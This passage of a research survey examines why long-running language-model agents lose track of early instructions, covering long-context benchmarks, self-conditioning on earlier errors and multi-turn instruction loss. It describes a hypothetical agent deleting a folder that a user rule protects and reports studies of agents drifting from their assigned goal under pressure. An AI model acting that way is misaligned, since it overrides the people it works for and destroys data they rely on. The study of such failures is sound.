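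*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced RULER's tasks of combining scattered items because leading models had nearly maximal scores on them. A low RULER score can still identify a weak model, as with Praxis, but a high one no longer shows that a model can use its whole context window.

### Windows of a million tokens

Some models with very long windows save computation by not reading all of the context in full detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, with sequences growing from 4K to 16K, 64K and finally a million tokens. In the larger model, some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and then select 1,024 entries for each new token. In a million-token context, these layers read 0.4 percent of the entries, plus the last 128 tokens in full. Other layers merge every 128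 tokens and read all of the resulting entries, roughly 8,000 at that length. The selection changes with every token and layer, so the model can reach any part of the context, but it has to select the right part first. On a set of four-choice questions about long documents, the larger model scored 51.5 percent before post-training, compared with 40.2 percent for its predecessor.

The ATLAS comparison covers 26 models at lengths from 8K to 1M tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24 percent lower when the range extended to 1M than when it stopped at 128K. The losses ran from 8.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5 percent for a version of GLM-4.7. Some of the steep losses occurred simply because the testers cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. This truncation can't explain much of the decline in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts about a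 million tokens. On a retrieval task with eight related items, Gemini averaged 85 up to 128K and 50 over the full range, which implies an average of about 45 between 128K and 1M.

The same model still scored 98 over the full range when it had to classify a new item from a long list of labeled examples. Overlooking part of the input does less harm in this task, because a model that misses half of the examples can learn the pattern from the rest. In the other task, a model that misses the item it needs can't recover it from the rest of the input. An agent's record contains both kinds of information. Hundreds of past commands show how a project's tools work, but perhaps only one line contains the rule against changing a certain folder.

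Engineers often call such decline "context rot", after the title of a 2025 report by the database company Chroma. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) applies the term to long searches. The decline depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text, though the name suggests length alone. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic texts at 128K and made the tasks harder. Several leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on many of the easy versions, but all of them dropped sharply on the hard ones.

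Newer models show the same weakness when each step of reasoning depends on the one before. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on chains of logical deductions with two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to 16 steps and became less accurate at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through 12 steps and was close to guessing at 22. Longer chains meant longer texts, but these stayed well within the models' context windows of 256K to a million tokens. Later models may handle longer chains.

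The 510,000-token record from the earlier example is not off-distribution merely because of its length for a model with a million-token window. Extension training has covered those distances, though sparsely, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that even sparse coverage can help a lot. The harness has to shorten runs that outgrow the window. Within the window, the more serious weakness is finding one line among hundreds of thousands of tokens and combining many lines that depend on one another. A model can lack these skills even at lengths it has trained on, so longer training sequences alone are unlikely to supply them.

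## Whether familiar short passages make a long record familiar

A model needs to find one line among half a million tokens only when its next prediction depends on that line, and most predictions don't. To complete a commit message, for example, it needs the last few edits and little else. This suggests a defense of the argument from breadth. Even if an agent's record as a whole resembles nothing in the training data, the model predicts it one token at a time, nearly always from a short stretch of recent text that could have come from a manual, a forum or a code file.

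In the notation for next-token prediction, the claim is that

p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_(t-1)) ≈ p(x_t | r_t, x_(t-w), ..., x_(t-1)).

Here w is the length of a recent window, perhaps a few hundred tokens, and r_t is a few earlier items that attention has retrieved, such as a file path. A typical window might contain a traceback, the list of function calls that led to an error. Programmers usually respond by opening the file it names, and the training data contain many examples of this. If the approximation holds, almost every step is familiar to the model, even if the sequence of steps is unusual.

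A mathematical argument suggests that the approximation should be good on average. Suppose the distant past carries at most I bits of information about all the text that follows. Knowing the past then improves token-by-token prediction of that text by at most I bits in total. In text with stable statistics, the gain per token shrinks as the recent window fills up, because recent tokens convey some of the same information. The gain at the w-th token therefore can't exceed the average gain over the first w tokens, which is at most I/w. With I = 1,000 bits and a window of 4,000 tokens, distant text improves prediction by at most a quarter of a bit per token. Sharan and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2018, and *Lost in the Middle* relates it to the observation that longer contexts improve the prediction of only a few tokens. But the limit applies to an average, so a single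 token could account for a large share of the gain.

### How often distant text changes a prediction

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of five means that the model gave the actual tokens a geometric mean probability of one in five.

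Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. They cut off its context at various lengths and found that text more than about 200 tokens back improved perplexity by only around 1 percent. Ten tokens of context were enough to predict words like "the", but rare words benefited from more than 200.

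Transformers used more text, but the pattern was similar. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a model with an 8,192-token context on books published before 1919. Its overall perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context, but words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier kept getting easier to predict up to the full 8,192. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" came 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the probability of the later "V" fell by a factor of over 20,000 (its loss rose by more than 10), but the average loss over the whole book would hardly change.

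Those models were small by present standards, but newer ones also predict most tokens from nearby text. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. At each sampled position, the researchers showed the model only the last 32 tokens, then widened the window until it confidently predicted the actual next token. In long documents, such as government reports and meeting transcripts, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80 percent of cases.

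That figure probably overstates how often a short window is enough. The sample included only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently with the full text, which leaves out the hardest ones. The test was also fairly lenient, because only the top choice had to be right. When Vakilian and colleagues required the short window to closely reproduce the model's probabilities for all likely next tokens, many more positions needed a large part of the text. This stricter standard is more relevant to agents whose software draws tokens at random from those probabilities.

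Small benefits from distant text are widespread. According to *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the context made more than 40 percent of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings, and the number that became harder to predict was consistently smaller. But this count doesn't measure how much the prediction of each token improved.

To find tokens with large benefits, Lizhe Fang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, compared each token's loss with and without the distant text. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, applied the method to 10,000 government reports of about 32,000 tokens each. A token counted as dependent on distant text if

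loss with the full text < 2, and loss with the last 4,096 tokens − loss with the full text > 2.

The first condition means that the model gave the token a probability above 13.5 percent when it had the full text. The second means that this probability was more than 7.4 times the probability it gave with only the recent text. Only 1.42 percent of tokens met both conditions. For another 25 percent, the model predicted the token better without the distant text. The sorting used Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, and distant text might help a stronger model on tokens where it didn't help this one.

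Those few tokens are nevertheless very informative about how well a model handles long texts. In experiments by Lizhe Fang's group, perplexity on them alone had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on long-reading tests, far stronger than the correlation for ordinary perplexity. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that a model limited to 4,096 tokens had about the same perplexity as models with long windows.

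Qiao and colleagues also found some evidence that skill at using distant text helps agents. They gave a model with 1.2 billion weights about 100 billion tokens of long-context training, saved copies along the way, and then gave each copy the same training on agent tasks. Copies with more long-context training generally did better at web search and tool use. But those copies had also had more training in total, so the improvement may not have come only from better use of distant text.

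A rate of 1.42 percent per token would add up to a high rate per action. If an action contains 100 tokens and each has an independent 1.42 percent chance of depending on distant text, about 76 percent of actions would include at least one such token. But these tokens cluster, with only six in some reports and 7,127 in one. An agent's record also differs from a government report, so the true share could be well above or below 76 percent.

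### A deletion 80,000 tokens after the rule

Suppose a user begins a task by telling the agent not to delete anything the auditors have asked for. A few steps later, the agent opens an email in which the auditors request the folder `exports/2023`. About 80,000 tokens after that, a program stops because the disk is full. The agent lists the largest folders and finds `exports/2023` at 41 gigabytes and `cache` at 38. It starts writing a command to remove a folder, and the next token determines which one.

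Nothing in the recent window is unusual. Forums have many threads in which someone with a full disk lists the largest folders and removes one. Suppose that, on the recent text alone, the model gives `exports/2023` a probability of 60 percent and `cache` 40 percent. If it also uses the rule and the email, the probabilities become 1 and 99 percent. (For simplicity, treat each folder name as one token.)

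The loss on `cache`, the right answer, then falls from 0.92 to 0.01. This lowers the average loss over 80,000 tokens by about 0.00001 and perplexity by about a thousandth of a percent. The test for tokens that depend on distant text would not identify this token either, because its loss falls by less than 2. Yet the agent is 60 times as likely to delete the auditors' files without the distant text, so a prediction can have serious consequences and barely affect any measure of how well the model predicts text.

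A defender of the local-window argument can reply that r_t exists for this purpose. If attention retrieves the rule and the email, the approximation gives the right answer. But r_t depends on the whole record, so the formula should really include a selection step,

r_t = R(x_1, ..., x_(t-1)).

Familiar short passages give us reason to trust the prediction once the model has the right items, but much less reason to trust R, which has to choose those items from a kind of record the model may rarely have processed. In the example, the email is fairly easy to find because it contains the folder's name. The rule shares no words with the recent window, so the model has to connect the folder with the auditors and the auditors with the rule.

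An agent can make a relevant rule easier to find by writing out a question before a risky step, such as whether any instruction limits what it may delete. The question adds words like "instruction" and "delete" to the recent text, which can help attention locate the rule. But the model still has to recognize that the step needs a check, and clearing space on a full disk looks routine.

Retrieval also gets harder when the record contains similar items, as agents' records often do after several readings of the same file. In a test named MRCR, a long conversation contains near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the response to a particular one. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *ACC* that GPT-5.1 scored 74 with two similar items and 48 with four, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 82 to 60. Both models date from 2025.

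Su and colleagues argue that ordinary training on recorded runs does little to improve this skill, because most of it teaches the model to choose the next tool call, which usually follows from the latest result. They rearranged 10,802 runs so that the model had to answer each run's original question directly from all the collected material, in shuffled order. Training on these examples raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's MRCR score from 50 to 68. Part of the gain may have come from imitating a stronger model, since DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the reasoning in the examples.

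The local-window argument explains why an agent can work competently late in a long run. At step 900, it can still write valid commands and fix the line a traceback points to, since both mostly require recent text. But a well-formed command at step 900 is no evidence that the agent is still following an instruction from step 1.

### Questions about a simulated run

The guessing game in *AgentLongBench* tests more directly how well models combine items from across a record. After each guess, the player learns which attributes were right. Shicheng Fang and colleagues made the simulated player forget some clues and repeat searches, which kept the game from ending too soon. They then asked models eight kinds of questions about the finished records, such as whether an item appeared in the search results of two particular rounds, or which item fit all the clues. The rules determine every correct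 answer, so no human or model has to judge the responses.

The dataset has 800 questions at each length from 32K to 4M tokens, though the tested models read at most 2M. Grok-4.1 kept an average score above 50 up to 2M. At 1M, Gemini 2.5 Flash had fallen below 40 and GPT-4.1 below 30, while the open models were close to zero. The three named models date from 2025.

The researchers also calculated how many tokens a model must go through to find and assemble the evidence for each question. The table gives averages for GPT-4.1 on records of 128K tokens.

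| Search results in the record | Subject of the question | Tokens needed for the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list for each attribute | Game's feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Only items that match every attribute | Game's feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Only items that match every attribute | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Full list for each attribute | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

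Accuracy falls steadily as the evidence gets longer, as one would expect if models do well when a small r_t is enough. This support is limited because the researchers devised the measure to explain the gap between the two subjects, and four averages can't separate the effect of evidence length from that of other differences between the questions, some of which require arithmetic.

The same researchers also tested software that applies the approximation almost literally. They gave a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model four memory systems, each set to retrieve five passages from the record. At most lengths, the model did better when it read the record itself. This result shows the limits of a small r_t, since a few passages don't contain enough information when the answer depends on clues from hundreds of rounds. It doesn't show that attention fails in the same way, because attention can draw on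 far more than five passages.

These questions resemble an exam on someone else's work. A real agent seldom has to name the round with the highest value, and it can often repeat a search instead of remembering the result. *LOCA-bench* tests agents that must explore and act as their context grows, and reports that reliability often declines with length there too.

The local-window argument also assumes that the recent window resembles training text. This assumption is safe when the window contains a file or an error message, but less safe when it contains the model's last ten attempts at the same repair.

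## What happens when a model reads its own earlier output

When an agent's recent window holds ten failed attempts at a repair, the model itself wrote much of what it is reading. The usual worry about such records starts from a multiplication. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, it gets 100 steps right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. More generally, an agent with accuracy p per step has a probability s of completing

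H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps without an error. For an even chance (s = 0.5), an accuracy of 99 percent gives 69 steps and 99.9 percent gives 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks a model can do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed."

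The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the task and that accuracy doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The first assumption is too pessimistic. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operate browsers and desktop programs, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of their 1,403 errors (52 percent) without help. One agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field, noticed at the next step, and reopened the airline's site three steps later. In the runs on live websites, agents recovered from only 66 of 201 errors (33 percent). If agents recover from half of their errors, an error rate of 1 percent per step leaves a 61 percent chance of getting through 100 steps (0.995^100), rather than 37 percent.

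The second assumption fails because errors tend to come in groups. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) used an artificial task on graphs to study why models repeat themselves, and found that one cause is a tendency to make the same error at successive steps. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies agents built on small models that repeat a tool call right after it has failed. Appending the failed call and its error message tells the model what went wrong, but also puts the text of the call in the context, where the model can copy it. Xu and others had earlier found that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to produce it again.

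An agent can read its own errors only after it has made one, so reading them can affect how many more errors follow and whether the agent recovers, but not the chance of a flawless run.

### A bound from imitation learning

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied how errors multiply in programs that learn by imitating an expert. One of their examples is a program that learns to steer a car in a racing game from a human player. The program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, differs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches. A run has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The program's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

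T²ε.

The program can first depart from the expert at any of T steps, with a probability of at most about ε at each. After that, it may be in situations the training examples never covered, and each remaining step, up to T of them, may incur the maximum loss of 1.

On some problems, a program that reads its own output makes far more mistakes than its error rate in training would suggest. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program is trained to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but later has to use its own previous output. According to his formula, a program with a 1 percent error rate in training makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps on average, whereas independent errors would give one.

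The bound improves if ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most

uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1 percent and u = 5, this bound is 5. The first bound is 1,000, which is the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing. But if a wrong action does lasting damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

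DAgger, the procedure proposed to achieve the better bound, runs the current program, has the expert give the right action for every situation the program reached, adds these answers to the training data and trains the program again. It requires an expert who can answer for any situation and a type of program that can imitate those answers well. Methods that train language models on their own runs follow the same idea.

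Pretraining is imitation of the first kind, since the model predicts each token from a passage that someone else wrote. The T²ε bound therefore applies in principle, but it describes the worst case, in which the program has learned nothing in training about the situations that follow a mistake. However, the forum threads and issue reports described earlier contain plenty of mistakes and some corrections, so a language model may have learned a good deal about what to do after an error, though the bound doesn't measure how much.

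### Wrong answers planted in the history

Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly matter. The model receives a list that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. At every turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "river" (−30), the correct answers are 12 and −18.

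The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Within 15 turns, even the best was more likely than not to have made a mistake, and the accuracy of individual turns kept falling. The decline could have been caused by the growing length of the text or the growing number of errors in it.

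To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers wrote the models' earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so models weren't penalized for inheriting an error. When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models did better, and those with over 200 billion weights were nearly perfect, so length alone was no longer a problem for them at 100 turns. But as the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a long series of wrong sums most likely continues with another wrong sum. If so, the model may be correctly predicting how the text would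 continue while failing at the task.

Removing old turns from the context reduced the effect. This is easy in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is rarely true of an agent's record. Telling the Gemma models to recheck their earlier totals helped in early turns, but the rechecking used up their context window sooner. The Qwen3 models made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

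Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer did better. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right rather than to continue the text. They also found that the models' reasoning never referred to the earlier answers, which the models didn't need because they could work from the list of words and numbers.

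A model can't ignore its earlier work as easily when its task is to improve it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to the problem they had to solve, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 52 to 18 percent accuracy with one wrong solution in the context. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99 percent with one and fell to 95 percent with two. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics, while the leading proprietary models lost little.

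Labeling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, models that were shown a wrong expression wrote new ones closer to it in structure than those they wrote without seeing it. The wrong solutions came from three of the open models, so most models were reading another model's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own solution repeatedly. Its accuracy declined from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

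Real agent runs offer weaker evidence. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for cases where an agent's earlier mistakes seemed to lead to more. They found this pattern in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated store, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. These figures measure how often mistakes repeat, but an agent that doesn't know how to do a step would keep failing at it even if its earlier mistakes were removed from its context.

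### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Early output can also do harm when it is a guess that the model should have postponed. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user, played by a small language model, first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages, at most one per turn.

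The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, elementary mathematics, describing tables and summarizing documents. Scores averaged 39 percent lower when the instruction arrived in pieces across several messages. As a control, the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message. Models kept 95.1 percent of their original score in that case, so splitting and rewording the instructions had removed little information.

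The researchers ran ten conversations for each instruction and defined two measures. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, a near-best case. Unreliability is the distance from the 10th percentile to the 90th. When instructions came in pieces instead of all at once, aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent. Good and bad conversations about the same instruction ended up about 50 points apart. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. Making them pick the most probable token every time didn't solve this. That setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability to 3 points with complete instructions, but it stayed at about 30 when the instructions came in pieces.

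Laban and Hayashi attribute the losses partly to premature answers. A model assumed missing details, proposed a full solution, and then kept it as new facts came in. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. The reasoning models' answers were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

A smaller experiment with two models on four of the tasks tested whether repeating the user's information would help.

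| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| List of all pieces, one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a last message that lists them all | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In both the second and last rows, the model's final answer follows a message that lists everything it needs. In the last row, an unfinished conversation comes before that message, and the scores are 14 and 18 points lower than in the second row. The model no longer has to collect facts from several messages, so something in the earlier conversation must be lowering the scores.

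Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that this shows a weakness in the models. They regard an early guess as reasonable behavior for an assistant that developers have trained to be helpful, because users dislike constant requests for clarification. The trouble starts when the simulated user doesn't object to a wrong guess and just adds the next fact. The model may take this as approval. In their notation, the probability of a response R to a conversation C is

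P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where I is what the user wants. The first factor is the ability to do a known task and the second is the ability to work out which task it is. Liu and colleagues place the failure in the second.

To test this, they had a language model, the mediator, rewrite the whole conversation as one explicit request before the assistant answered. The mediator followed guidelines that another model had drawn from a few failed conversations, each paired with the complete instructions. They used four of the six tasks and, unlike the original study, put the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's reported score was 92.7 percent with complete instructions (though its four task scores average 91), 48.5 percent when the instructions came in pieces, and 72.6 percent when the mediator was added. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, the figures were 94.7, 60.8 and 81.9 percent. The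 mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 54 to 74 percent, while a plain summary of the conversation raised it to 55 and a memory system that retrieved facts about the user raised it to 57.

The results support the claim that the models can do these tasks but the conversation obscures what the task is. They don't show that larger or better-trained models can't help because necessary information is missing. The user has stated every piece by the last message, and the mediator, itself a language model, reconstructs the request from that same conversation. Working out what a user wants from a messy record is also a capability that agents need.

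The mediator results also don't show how much of the problem comes from the user's vagueness and how much from the model's own replies. Liu and colleagues instruct the mediator to use only details that the user provided, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples", so the assistant that receives the rewritten request never reads the earlier wrong answers. The improvement may come partly from clearer wording and partly from the removal of those answers.

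An agent has an advantage over the model in these conversations because a test program reports every failure, while a polite user may let a wrong guess pass.

### Replacing the model's replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer, using 2,973 finished conversations of the same split kind. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write that answer again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, which are much newer than those in the original study.

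Replacing the models' earlier replies with a one-word placeholder raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by 14 to 22 points, about 19 on average, so the replacement recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated the placeholder until it matched the length of each original reply. The improvement was practically the same (6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the single word), so it didn't come from shortening the context.

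The average change is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. Blanking out the model's earlier replies raised scores by 22 points on tool calls and lowered them by 13 on code. A likely reason is that a half-finished function is useful to build on, whereas models tend to just copy a tool call with guessed arguments. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points overall without its earlier replies. Among tasks with a clear right answer, blanking out the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

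Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 64 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Of the individual replacements, 58 percent changed nothing, 32 percent helped and 11 percent hurt. A reply's distance from the end barely predicted the effect of replacing it. The 64 percent figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers picked conversations that had failed and tried about six replacements in each, so a few would have improved by luck. When they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, 72 percent gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

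Ordinary conversations depend even less on the model's earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations with four models. Replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often produced responses as good as those from the full history, with about an eighth of the context. However, 36 percent of the users' messages made sense on their own, so many requests didn't need the history. Agents' steps are usually more connected, and an agent that loses the record of its earlier actions may not know which files it has already changed.

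### Conversations between models

When two copies of a model talk to each other, almost everything they read is model output, and no test program or user interrupts. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against copies of themselves and then against one another. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. Conversations between copies started in the same region of this 384-dimensional space and then moved apart, each toward an area typical of its model. The same happened when the copies had no side to defend. Ko and Geiping call these areas attractors, a term for states that a changing system tends to settle into.

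Ko and Geiping's main measure doesn't establish that the areas are distinct. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and they take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spreads of both groups, so the measure can't fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models with published scores are below 2. The areas may still be distinct, because a wide group next to a narrow one can score that low even if their centers differ.

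The differences in style are easier to interpret. A separate model rated each reply for several traits. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 out of 1 for comments about the conversation itself, and the next-highest model scored 0.12. Claude Haiku's partners also made more of these comments than they did with copies of themselves. Often, one partner influenced the other more than the reverse. On a scale from 0 (a model ended where it does with its own copy) to 1 (it ended where its partner does), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67.

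Ko and Geiping also describe a case that Anthropic published in 2025, in which more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to strings of symbols. Anthropic named this pattern "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown. But such amplification doesn't always occur, because when Ko and Geiping's models discussed a topic without an assigned side, their opinions settled at a level typical of the model instead of growing more extreme.

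A tool-using agent is less exposed to this than two copies of a model chatting with each other, because command outputs and web pages bring in text that the model didn't write. But the agent's record also contains its plans, notes and explanations of its earlier choices, and a test program won't report errors in those.

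## How early instructions and goals lose their hold

An agent's record begins with its instructions, and every later plan, note or command output makes them a smaller part of the text. Models often follow these instructions less well as a conversation or run goes on. This is a form of drift, a measured change in a model's behavior caused by what has accumulated in its context while its weights stay the same. The most common explanation, which is probably part of the cause, is that the instructions receive less attention as the text grows. Several experiments suggest, however, that the content of the later text matters more than its length.

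### A shrinking share of attention

As noted earlier, a token loses attention weight as the text grows, unless its score rises. The same applies to a whole set of instructions. If they are n tokens long, each with a score of s, and N later tokens have a score of zero, the instructions receive the share

π = n e^s / (n e^s + N).

If 200 tokens of instructions each have an attention score of 2, they receive 60 percent of the attention when the context holds 1,000 other tokens, 13 percent when it holds 10,000 and 1.5 percent when it holds 100,000. Researchers call this effect attention dilution.

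In practice, later tokens have different attention scores. A token with a score of 3 takes about as much weight as 20 tokens with a score of zero, so 5,000 tokens scoring 3 reduce the instructions' share about as much as 100,000 tokens scoring zero. Dilution therefore depends on the later tokens' scores as well as their number.

Instructions that receive a small average share of attention can still have a large effect. A transformer runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and one head may give the instructions most of its weight while the others attend to recent text. The model can also pick up an instruction from its earlier replies, such as continuing in French after ten answers in French.

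### Eight rounds between two chatbots

In an early test, Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, 2024). Each copy had its own system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts at the start of a conversation. One prompt might require French and the other a joyful tone. To check whether the first copy still followed its prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a neutral question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. For the French prompt, software then estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

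Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually followed its own prompt less and its partner's prompt more. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Both models are now several generations old.

The researchers also tracked the share π in a single attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, after the partner's message had arrived. If every token received equal weight, the share would fall smoothly with each new token. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own text resembles its prompt internally, while text from someone else introduces new material that draws attention away. Tool outputs in an agent's record might have the same effect.

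Attention and compliance fell together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. The researchers therefore raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and reduced the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Compliance improved, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell somewhat. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, and worked better than the attention change in the later rounds. So attention to the prompt affects compliance, but the drift may have had another cause, because extra attention could compensate for that too.

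### A fund manager with two possible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested agents that had to keep to a goal while using tools. Each agent managed investments for a fictional firm, choosing between profitable stocks that polluted and clean stocks that were less profitable. The system prompt set the agent's goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing emissions. In every simulated quarter, the agent received prices, news and emails, and then bought or sold stocks. Many of the messages contained arguments for the other goal, but none contained a direct order to adopt it.

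The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. Their main score was

drift through action = max(0, φ_b − φ_e),

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal, in the baseline run (b) and the test run (e). If the share was 80 percent in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure, the drift was 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, measured how far the agent failed to sell unsuitable stocks it already held. The researchers averaged scores over 20 runs.

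When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted under pressure. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the generally stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended above 0.9. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Nearly all of this drift disappeared when the prompt included a few more sentences calling the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and telling it to ignore the alternative. These sentences hardly changed the length of the context, so length can't have been the main reason the agents drifted.

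Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to switch goals. In this version, the prompt made low emissions the final goal but told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. This first phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters, or up to about 90,000 tokens, and the agent then had 10 quarters to switch back to the emissions goal. Drift generally grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters even without pressure from messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs. But after 64 quarters, with added pressure, its score for drift through inaction was 0.72, because it kept most of the polluting stocks it had bought earlier.

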